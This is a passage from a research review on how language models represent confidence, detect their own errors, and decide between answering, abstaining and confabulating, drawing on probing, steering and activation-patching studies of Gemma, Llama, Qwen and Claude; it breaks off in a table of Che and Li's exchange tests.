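The relation between stated confidence and accuracy in a model's hidden states changes when the same prompt asks for both a rating and a worked solution. Miao and Ungar computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low-confidence questions from the average for high-confidence ones, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it also asked for a solution, they pointed in partly opposite directions at some layers, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Steering the model toward higher or lower ratings under this combined prompt also reduced its accuracy.

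They call this reversal the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for a sign of competence. But the prompt tells the model to give its rating before solving the problem, and the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem or from some other difference in wording. Either way, it is a good reason to ask for the rating in a separate run.

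### A rating formed just after the answer

A model that rates its confidence after answering might evaluate the answer only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these two possibilities mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contained the question, the model's own answer and a line break, followed by instructions for rating the answer. The hidden state at the line break can't reflect the request for a rating, because the request comes later.

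Steering the hidden state at the line break toward high or low confidence changed the model's eventual rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the rating, had the strongest effect in layers 30 to 35. This order is consistent with the model forming an evaluation at the line break and retrieving it later.

The researchers then used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. For answers that the model had rated highly, they replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other questions. The ratings fell to the lowest category. Restoring only the original hidden state at the line break partly reversed the drop, while restoring the state of the next token had no effect.

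Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at the line break stores only the content of the answer by swapping that state between questions. A state from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-rated one. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect, so the state seems to carry information about confidence itself.

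Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the last position to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Blocking attention to either the neighboring token or the whole question and answer changed it in about 10%. The last position therefore doesn't seem to evaluate the answer from scratch. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break made no difference, possibly because the information reached the last position through the many instruction tokens in between. They accept that other mechanisms may also contribute. They found similar evidence in Qwen2.5 7B and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

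Interventions on the last token before the answer, which most pre-answer probes read, had no effect on the confidence rating the model gave after the answer. The answer was already in the prompt, so these interventions couldn't affect the rating by changing the answer. Even so, the result suggests that pre-answer probes and ratings given after the answer draw on different hidden states.

#### What the rating adds to token probabilities

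Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. The comparison is uneven because the hidden state has 5,376 entries, which give a probe far more information than six numbers. Still, it shows that the ratings aren't just a readout of token probabilities. The ratings were no better than the average token probability at predicting errors, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

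Kumaran and colleagues interpret the results using two models of confidence from research on human decisions. In a first-order model, the signal that selects an answer also determines confidence in it. For a language model, that signal would be the token probabilities. In a second-order model, a partly separate process evaluates the answer and can signal that it is wrong. For example, someone who can't recall the capital of Australia might say "Sydney" and then recognize the mistake. The separate hidden state at the line break and its influence on the ratings favor the second-order model.

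### Detecting and correcting errors

In a second-order model, the evaluation that produces the rating could also help the model find its own mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and then asked for a second answer. The model judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its second answers raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

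A model that gives its best answer a probability of only 0.2 has good reason to think the answer is wrong, even without a second signal. So they go too far when they argue that a first-order system couldn't detect its own errors because the answer it chose always has the highest confidence. A purely first-order system can't, however, come to prefer a different answer.

Token probabilities didn't predict which wrong answers Gemma would flag (AUROC 0.481), but its earlier confidence ratings did (0.737). A probe on the hidden state at the line break, before Gemma was asked to check its answer, separated the errors Gemma flagged from those it accepted with an AUROC of 0.89. The probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer is right, and Gemma accepted more than two-thirds of its wrong answers.

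Predicting whether the model could correct an error was much harder. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the replacements were right. Its stated confidence was almost useless for predicting which replacements were right (0.524), and the probe was only slightly better (0.614). Probes scored 0.81 to 0.86 in a variant where Kumaran and colleagues gave the model wrong answers it hadn't written. But a correct second answer there may only mean that the model already knew the fact, so the probe could score well by detecting easy questions.

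The researchers also tested whether the line break causes the model to detect errors. They measured detection with

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal curve. A value of 0 means that the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Replacing the answer's input vectors with averages reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line break's hidden state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89.

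In an otherwise normal run, however, replacing the line break's hidden state with an average had no effect at any layer. Doing the same to the answer's last token was very damaging in the early and middle layers. At layer 27, replacing only the answer token's state gave a d′ of 0.82, and replacing both states gave 0.31. The state at the line break can therefore support error detection, but the model doesn't depend on it, because the answer's last token carries much of the same information.

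### Forecasts that are mostly fixed before reasoning

Calibration matters more in forecasting than in trivia because a forecaster's stated probability is part of its answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events from retrieved articles. The model reasons in writing, then gives an answer and a probability. Probes at the end of the prompt distinguished right from wrong forecasts with an AUROC of about 0.76. A probe late in the reasoning did about as well, as did the model's stated probability.

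The stated probabilities were less well calibrated than the late probe's, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093 compared with 0.044. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe's advantage was smaller on two sets of questions from other news sources, where its ECE was 0.064 and 0.140, compared with 0.089 and 0.178 for the stated probabilities.

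The model's stated probabilities were on the wrong scale, but they ranked the forecasts as well as the probe did, so they weren't missing information that only a probe could find. The probe had been trained on thousands of graded forecasts, while the stated probabilities had not been corrected. Adjusting them with the same grades might remove most of the difference.

In another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.783 compared with 0.691. The advantage remained after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the model had already mentioned a probability in its reasoning. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's advantage after a similar control was 0.055, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

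When a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster had to answer without reasoning first, its answer matched the one it gave most often with reasoning on 67% of questions. Its stated confidence hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the prompt largely determines these forecasts, but the task may be unusual. The smaller model was right on 86 to 94% of questions when the supplied articles mentioned the correct answer, and on about 30% when they didn't. The task is therefore largely to pick an answer from the articles, which may need little reasoning. On competition mathematics, where reasoning matters much more, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that pre-answer probes got worse as reasoning grew longer.

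The probe also responded to changes that didn't show up in the written reasoning. Removing a single article sometimes moved the stated probability by more than 5 points, and in 23% of those cases the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these cases. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector", but leaving something out of the reasoning isn't necessarily lying, and the stated probability already reflected the change.

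### Feeling of knowing after a model learns new facts

Psychologists use the term feeling of knowing for a person's sense, before recalling a fact, that they will be able to recall it. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, apply it to a model's reply to "Can you answer this question correctly?", without implying any subjective experience. They score the reply by

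J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities of the two possible replies. J resembles Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), but it comes from the model's ordinary output rather than an added one.

They then fine-tuned seven models on factual questions and measured how well J predicted correct answers. The last column gives the result when they trained the models on the facts first and then on the yes–no judgment.

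| Model | Accuracy gain from new facts | AUROC of J, original | After new facts | After facts, then judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 points | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 points | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12 points | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 points | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 points | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 points | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
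| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 points | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Learning new facts made the judgment less accurate in six of the seven models, though the drop was usually small. Fine-tuning can also damage a model more generally. In the main experiment, ordinary training on 5,000 trivia questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on those questions from 68% to 87%, but lowered its accuracy on new ones from 67% to 55%. The AUROC of J on the new questions fell from 0.688 to 0.519.

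General damage doesn't fully explain the fall in AUROC. Fu and colleagues also used a gentler method that trained the model to correct only the wrong part of its own replies. Accuracy on new questions stayed at 68%, but the AUROC still fell to 0.603. Training the judgment on several intermediate versions of the model raised the AUROC to 0.770, and a final round of reinforcement learning raised it to 0.809. After that, the model still predicted that it could answer 43% of the questions it would get wrong, down from 68% originally.

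The judgment also needed retraining each time the model learned new facts. When the researchers trained it only once and then taught the model two more sets of facts, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754. When they retrained it after each set, its AUROC stayed at about 0.80.

Gottesman and Geva's KEEN probe seems to have worked better after fine-tuning, since its scores rose along with the model's accuracy even though the probe was not retrained. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but they suggest that hidden states can reflect newly learned facts that a model's stated judgment does not.

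Fu and colleagues also found that J becomes more extreme as the model reasons. They interrupted Qwen2.5-7B at different points while it worked on math problems and asked whether it could solve the problem. Its replies moved steadily closer to a definite yes or no. Their analysis compares the early replies with the model's final yes or no, so it shows that the judgment becomes more settled but doesn't test whether it becomes more accurate.

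### Ratings that carry useful information

Stated confidence predicts success poorly in Gemma 3 4B but much better in other models. In the table above, the original Qwen2.5-32B predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.819 when asked.

Stated confidence can also improve results. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their confidence before and after solving each problem, and higher ratings went with higher accuracy. They then built a system around Claude Sonnet 4.6 that uses both ratings to decide whether to accept an answer or try again, with a rule learned from 100 separate problems. On each new attempt, the model receives the earlier answers, their ratings and its reasons for those ratings. If there are several attempts, another step selects the final answer.

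| Method | Accuracy | Attempts per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Four attempts, combined | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Retries guided by ratings | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

On 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, the guided system did better than always making four attempts and cost 45% less. The ratings weren't the only reason, because the new attempts also benefited from feedback on the earlier ones. But the ratings evidently contain enough information to help decide where more computation is worthwhile.

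The ratings were much less useful for choosing between attempts at the same problem. Cao and colleagues found that they often varied little between attempts and didn't reliably identify the best one, so the team withheld the ratings from the step that selects the final answer. The early probe that Bulut tested had the same weakness.

### Making ratings match internal signals

If a probe predicts a model's accuracy better than the model's own ratings do, the probe can be used to correct the ratings. Miao and Ungar did this by steering the model. For each question, a probe at the end of the prompt estimates the model's accuracy. The system then chooses the steering strength that should produce a matching rating and asks the model for the rating in a separate run. On competition mathematics, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to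 0.033 in Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B.

These are large improvements, but the final ratings are averages over 50 runs per question and mostly repeat the probe's estimate, which the system could report directly. The experiment is more informative about how to control the ratings, since a single direction moved them up or down in all three models, and a direction found on mathematics also worked on trivia. The direction may partly represent general caution, because Miao and Ungar found it by comparing prompts that told the model to be more or less confident.

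A model can also be trained to state better confidence ratings. Cacioli sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions. He then trained the model to give its most common answer with a confidence based on how many of the ten were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all. He calls this signal self-consistency, but counting right answers requires reference answers, so the signal is closer to Miftakhova and Zaytsev's graded error risk than to agreement between samples.

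The original, preregistered plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. But training this way lowered the AUROC of the confidence ratings from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low confidence targets, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95% confidence.

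In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli repeated the training without the filter, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the confidence targets between questions, it was 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not just from practice with the format. On multiple-choice questions, which weren't part of the training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

The ratings were still poorly calibrated. Almost every rating was either 5% or 95%, and the model was right 22% of the time when the rating was 5% and 77% of the time when it was 95%. Its accuracy on trivia was also 7.5 points lower than before training, possibly because the training data included many wrong answers. The result comes from a single small model.

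Reinforcement learning is another way to train ratings. Sarfati and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to reproduce DCPO, a method that trains a model's reasoning and its stated confidence separately. They compared it with a probe that read the hidden state just before the final answer, using 580 solutions to competition problems. The probe ranked solutions better than any signal from the model's output, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for the best of those signals. But after they rescaled the stated confidence using graded examples, it was slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 compared with 0.143.

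## How a model comes to answer, abstain or confabulate

A probe can predict that a model will answer wrongly without explaining why the model answers instead of abstaining. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In their account, the model declines to answer by default, but this default is suppressed when it recognizes a familiar name or topic. It confabulates when the name is familiar but the fact is missing.

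### Tracing a reply with attribution graphs

The evidence comes from attribution graphs, which map how a model's features lead to one output token. Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the feedforward blocks across all the model's layers. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They removed the minor contributions and grouped related features by hand under labels such as "can't answer".

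The graph describes an imitation of the model, so any mechanism it shows is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested each hypothesis by strengthening or suppressing the features in Claude itself and observing how its replies changed.

### Declining by default

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologizes and replies that it can't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The graph for the start of this reply contains two competing pathways. Sports-related features promote naming a sport, while the "can't answer" features promote an apology and have the stronger effect.

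Lindsey and colleagues infer that the "can't answer" features are on by default, because they get direct input from features that are active in user-assistant conversations generally. A group of "unknown name" features further strengthens the "can't answer" features. The name's tokens and a general feature for first names both activate this group, so any name seems to count as unfamiliar unless something else in the model indicates otherwise.

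The default depends on the chat format. When Claude continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". In ordinary text, a sentence like this nearly always ends with a sport, so a guess is a reasonable continuation.

Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Claude answers "Basketball". Features related to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. This inhibition allows Claude to answer, but the word "basketball" comes from other pathways. One is specific to Jordan, and the word "sport" activates another that favors sports in general.

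### A familiar researcher and the wrong paper

To study a natural confabulation, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's less famous coauthors, Claude said it couldn't confidently name one of his papers.

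None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Batson. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. This fits the idea that a familiar name had suppressed the default without the right fact being available. The researchers then changed the features in each prompt:

| Question about | Change | Claude's reply |
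|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Doesn't decline |
| Batson's paper | Activate "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
| Karpathy's paper | Strongly suppress the "known" features | Eventually declines |

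Most of these results support the account, and the Karpathy result is the most informative because the model had confabulated without any intervention. But it is only one example, and it doesn't clearly involve a missing fact. Karpathy and the ImageNet paper are closely associated with deep learning, so the error could also be an associated hallucination of the kind Cheang and colleagues described. Claude may have retrieved a misleading association that its "known answer" features couldn't distinguish from a true one.

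A summary for general readers, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes such errors as cases where Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. That description doesn't fit this example well, since Claude's guess evidently drew on Karpathy's field of research. The account requires only that the model doesn't know what the question asks about the person.

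### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they regard as proof that a mechanism exists in particular contexts, not as a measure of how common it is. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of the model's computation.

The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism, both for this reason and because the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the Jordan question.

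The graphs also take the model's attention weights as given. They can show what information moves from the name to the end of the prompt, but not why a head attends to the name. If recognizing an entity changes how much attention its name receives, an attribution graph will miss that effect.

The graphs also do not establish how much Claude represents about its own knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues say the mechanism might reflect something deeper, or the model might just be making a plausible guess, based on the entity, about what it is likely to know. The Karpathy error is what one would expect from such a guess.

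### Steering Gemma with the entity latents

Ferrando and colleagues had earlier tested a similar idea in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using the known-entity and unknown-entity latents they had found by comparing firing rates. They asked the model 100 questions about unknown entities and steered it at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction. Without steering, the model declined to answer some of the questions.

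Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline almost all the questions for all four entity types, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced abstention slightly. In one example, it led the model to invent an answer about the nonexistent player Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. As a control, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen latents at the same layer and strength. The effects of the entity latents were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

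The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states themselves, and the latents have much less effect at values that occur naturally. Another of Ferrando and colleagues' tests avoids such large additions. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they computed

W_new = W − W dᵀ d

where d is the unknown-entity direction, written as a row vector of length 1. The subtraction removes the part of the matrix's output that lies along d, so no layer can write in that direction. The altered model declined far fewer questions, which is good evidence that something written along this direction contributes to abstention. It could include more than the unknown-entity signal, because a model represents many properties in overlapping directions.

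*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a model along a familiarity direction greatly changes how often it abstains. Steering toward "unfamiliar" raised abstention from 24% to 100%. Steering toward "familiar" lowered it from 73% to 0% on questions about unknown and invented entities, and the model fluently made up biographies instead. In the Polish tests, steering along random directions of the same length never made the model decline to answer and eventually reduced its output to nonsense.

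A model can represent unfamiliarity in more than one direction, and only some of these directions promote abstention. Galeone and colleagues found one that separated invented from real entities perfectly but lowered the probabilities of words that begin a refusal.

#### Different sides of the same decision

Lindsey and colleagues say their results corroborate those from Gemma. Both experiments link recognition to abstention but differ in which signal has the greater effect. In Claude, the "known answer" features could make the model answer a question it would otherwise decline, while activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make it decline the Jordan question. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model abstain almost always, while adding the known-entity direction had only a slight effect.

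Removing the unknown-entity direction from Gemma's weights greatly reduced abstention, so the slight effect isn't because Gemma had little abstention to lose. Gemma's results therefore fit a simpler account at least as well, in which a signal of unfamiliarity triggers abstention and nothing has to suppress a default. The experiments used different features and strengths, so the contrast may not reflect a real difference between the models.

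#### Less attention to unfamiliar names

The Gemma experiments also cover the part of the mechanism that attribution graphs leave out. Ferrando and colleagues copied activations from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones to find the attention heads that carry an entity's attributes to the last position. Two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, were important for all four entity types. Both attended more to the entity's name when the entity was known.

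Steering the name's last token with the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention, even for known entities, while the known-entity latent increased it. A random vector of the same length served as a control. Steering with unknown-entity latents had a subtler effect in the 9-billion-parameter model.

A model that gives a name little attention but still answers must rely more on the rest of the question, such as the word "sport". This could explain why the unassociated hallucinations in Cheang and colleagues' data depended so little on the subject's name, although neither team tested this.

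### Reusing a mechanism from the base model

The sparse autoencoders behind the Gemma latents were trained on the base model, the version before chat fine-tuning, yet the latents also affected abstention in the chat model. A direction from the base model would be unlikely to control abstention so well if fine-tuning had created an entirely new detector for unfamiliar names. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning reused an existing recognition signal and connected it to declining to answer.

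Recognizing a name would also help a base model, for example in determining how much to draw on stored facts about it. Gemma's developers then included training examples that encourage the model to decline instead of hallucinating, which could have led fine-tuning to connect recognition to the choice between answering and declining. Lindsey and colleagues propose a similar history for harmful requests, in which the model learns about many separate kinds of harm in initial training and fine-tuning connects them to refusal.

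The evidence for reuse is suggestive but indirect. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's internal structure intact, so finding the same direction in the base and fine-tuned models isn't surprising. A stronger test would measure how much the latent raises the probability of declining to answer in the base model and at several stages of fine-tuning.

If fine-tuning creates the connection, different training could produce different defaults. Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B tries to answer by default. On ConfabQA, it declined only questions about recent events and attempted all the obscure older ones. Of the 32,768 SAE latents searched, several were associated with declining, but none clearly marked confabulation. The latents most strongly associated with wrong answers reflected the question's topic or phrasing.

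Kazei also steered the model away from declining on 30 questions it had declined. At the strongest setting, 77% of its replies were wrong answers and few were correct, so the model mostly hadn't known the answers. Under the same steering, 93% of 30 originally correct answers stayed correct. This fits the view that the model produces some answer unless a separate signal makes it decline.

The missing confabulation latent is weaker evidence, because the autoencoder captured only about half the variance in the hidden states and was trained on the base version of Qwen. Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude and Gemma as models that decline by default, because it declined nearly all the recent questions it didn't answer correctly. But a model that has learned to decline whenever it detects a recent date would behave the same way.

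### Relations that make guessing easy

Familiarity concerns the entity, but a question also specifies a relation, such as a company's CEO or a landmark's country. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much more likely to invent answers for some relations than for others, even when every entity is made up.

They measured how well a simple formula could turn the hidden-state representation of a subject into that of the correct answer, which they call the object. For each relation, they used 75% of a set of real subject–object pairs to fit

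ô = W s + b

where s is the subject's vector, ô is the predicted object vector, and W and b are a matrix and a vector shared by all subjects in that relation. On the remaining pairs, they computed

linearity = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

where o is the actual object's vector and cos is cosine similarity. A high score means that the formula moves the subject's vector much closer to the direction of the right object.

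Lu and colleagues then built SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions about made-up subjects, with 200 for each of 15 relations. A check against Wikipedia and Wikidata found no conflict for 2,995 of the names. The correct response was always to decline, and a language model judged whether each reply did so or committed to an answer. Its judgments matched a manual check of 200 replies. Some of the invented answers were:

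| Relation | Linearity | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 0.62 | Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems? | Golan Vekstein |
| Star's constellation | 0.92 | Which constellation is Bolo-03459 part of? | Scorpius |
| Landmark's country | 0.94 | What country is Tedoso Hall in? | United States |

The correlation between a relation's linearity and its rate of invented answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 in 7- and 8-billion-parameter chat models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It was 0.90 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.58 in one with 123 billion. Because these correlations are across only 15 relations, a value of 0.58 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.84, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

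The researchers' explanation is that a linear relation gives the model an easy way to produce a plausible answer for any subject. The linear formula returns a vector even for a made-up landmark, and that vector may be close to the vectors of real countries. A relation such as a person's father depends more on facts about the individual, so a model without those facts has less basis for an answer and may be more likely to decline.

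The idea is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The relation's formula was fitted to real entities, and the researchers didn't test whether it predicts the particular answer a model invents. The score also partly depends on how similar the possible answers are. A formula that always returned the average country vector, whatever the subject, could score well if all country vectors pointed in similar directions. Controls suggest that linearity adds something beyond such properties of the answers, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the two.

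Linearity also predicted what kind of mistake models made about real entities. When a relation was more linear, more of the wrong answers were real things of the right type (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). For less linear relations, the models more often invented a name, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. This is probably partly because some relations have few possible answers. Almost any constellation a model names will be real, for example, but a name it guesses for someone's father usually won't belong to a real person.

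The models also answered attempted questions more accurately when the relation was more linear. This linear structure may therefore help a model answer when it has the fact and make it more likely to guess when it doesn't.

### Predictions for three kinds of question

The relation fits into the default-abstention account as a source of pressure to answer. In Claude, the sports features favored naming a sport even for Batkin. A simplified version of the competition is

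decline if D − K > A

where D is the default push toward declining, K is the suppression from recognizing the entity or topic, and A is the push toward giving some answer. The inequality isn't from either team, but it makes the account's predictions easier to compare.

| Question | State of the model | Predicted reply |
|---|---|---|
| Known entity, known fact | K is high, and A favors the right answer | Correct answer |
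| Known entity, unknown fact | K is fairly high, and A favors a plausible guess | Confabulation |
| Unknown entity | K is near zero | Abstention, unless A is strong |

**Known entity, known fact.** On the Michael Jordan prompt, Claude answers correctly and its features show the predicted pattern. If Claude can answer only when its default of declining is suppressed, weakening the "known answer" features should make it decline even though the fact is still stored. When these features were weakened, Claude sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty, which only partly supports the prediction.

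**Known entity, unknown fact.** The internal evidence that recognizing an entity makes a model less likely to decline comes mostly from the Karpathy prompt. Several behavioral results are consistent with this claim. For example, small Bielik models correctly identified athletes but credited them with false achievements. In Cheang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, teaching Llama to abstain worked poorly for associated errors, as one would expect if this training mainly teaches the model to decline when the subject is unfamiliar. Neither the Bielik nor the Llama experiment measured features like those in Claude. A better test would use many facts that a model lacks, vary the fame of the entities, and check whether stronger "known entity" activity makes the model less likely to decline.

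**Unknown entity.** Claude declined the questions about Batkin and Batson, and Gottesman and Geva found that models hedged more about entities with low KEEN scores. But the prediction doesn't hold in general without A. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, models often answered questions about nonexistent entities, and how often depended on the relation. Even with A, the prediction may not apply to models like Qwen3-1.7B, where D seems to be low for most questions.

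## Whether the model uses the signals it carries

Much of the evidence for the default-abstention account comes from steering experiments, in which researchers push a hidden state toward "unknown entity" and the model declines to answer. This result doesn't show that the model relies on that signal whenever it answers or abstains, because a push far beyond the signal's usual values may affect later layers in ways that ordinary differences in the signal never do.

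### Four claims about a feature

Che and Li distinguish four claims about a feature, such as an SAE latent or a direction found by a probe:

- Association: the feature differs between two kinds of input, such as questions about known and unknown entities.
- Control: pushing the feature changes the model's behavior.
- Sufficiency: the feature's natural value on one kind of input is enough to produce the behavior that goes with it.
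- Use: the model's own computation depends on the feature, so changing its natural value changes the behavior.

A probe's AUROC supports only the claim of association, and steering adds support for the claim of control. To test the other two claims, Che and Li pair each question about an unknown entity with a question of the same type about a known one and swap the feature's values between the two. Installation gives the known-entity question the value from the unknown-entity question and tests whether the model starts declining to answer. Removal does the reverse and tests whether the model stops declining. Every value they insert occurred naturally on another question.

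If A is the share of questions that the model declines,

installation = [A(known, with unknown's value) − A(known)] / [A(unknown) − A(known)]

removal = [A(unknown) − A(unknown, with known's value)] / [A(unknown) − A(known)]

The denominator is the natural contrast, the difference in abstention between the two kinds of question. A result of 1 means exchanging the feature accounts for the whole contrast, and 0 means it accounts for none.

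### The entity latents at natural values

Che and Li first repeated Ferrando and colleagues' experiment, steering Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity latent on 400 questions about unknown entities. Steering raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0%, based on a language model's labels, which they had checked against human annotations. The original scoring rule, which searched the replies for set phrases, would have put the steered rate at 92.3%.

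This steering raised the latent to about 118, far outside its natural range. Before any edit, its median at the name was 4.8 and its maximum was 31.7. On another 400 questions, Che and Li set the latent to a chosen value only at the last token of the name.

| Latent's value at the name | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5 (near the 95th percentile) | 38.5% |
| 117.8 (reached by steering) | 49.0% |

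Setting the latent to a high but natural value raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The edit was strong enough to test the latent fairly, because to reach a given value, Che and Li had to add about 3.5 times as much of the latent's direction as the autoencoder would use to represent the same change.

Applying even the extreme value at one token added only 12 points, while steering every token from the name onward added 46. Most of the steering effect therefore seems to depend on the later tokens, which are closer to the reply. The natural-value test left those tokens unedited, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect there.

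The exchange tests used 148 pairs of questions. Gemma declined 45 of the known-entity questions and 86 of the unknown-entity ones, a difference of 41. Installing the unknown-entity latent's value made it decline five more, which is 0.12 of that difference (5/41).

| Latent | Installation (95% interval) | Removal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
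| Known-entity | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) |

All four results are compatible with no effect, but also with an effect of a quarter to two-fifths of the contrast. They are good evidence that neither latent carries most of the difference, but only weak evidence that the latents contribute nothing. The low figures for the unknown-entity latent aren't very surprising, since it often stays inactive on unknown entities.

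Paired questions that call the same entity by a common or a rare name give a clearer result. Copying the whole hidden state at the common name into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the full 11.2-point advantage of the common name. Copying only the value of the known-entity latent changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6). The hidden state at the name therefore contains information that helps the model answer, but this latent doesn't account for the common name's advantage.

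### Opposite results in Llama and Gemma

A single latent may capture only a small part of the familiarity signal, so Che and Li also tested a dense direction, which can use every entry of the hidden state. They computed it as the difference between the average layer-15 hidden states for unknown and known entities, taken at the last token of the entity's name.

They added a test for these directions called downstream rescue. They changed an earlier layer to make unknown entities look more like known ones, which lowered abstention. They then restored the natural value in layer 15 while leaving the earlier change in place. Rescue is the fraction of the lost abstention that returns.

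| Questions the model declined | Llama 3.1 8B (of 400) | Gemma 2 2B (of 148) |
|---|---|---|
| Known entity | 120 | 45 |
| Known entity, unknown partner's value installed | 280 | 56 |
| Unknown entity | 299 | 86 |
| Unknown entity, known partner's value in its place | 287 | 61 |
| Unknown entity, earlier layer changed | 249 | 64 |
| Unknown entity, earlier layer changed and layer 15 restored | 262 | 66 |

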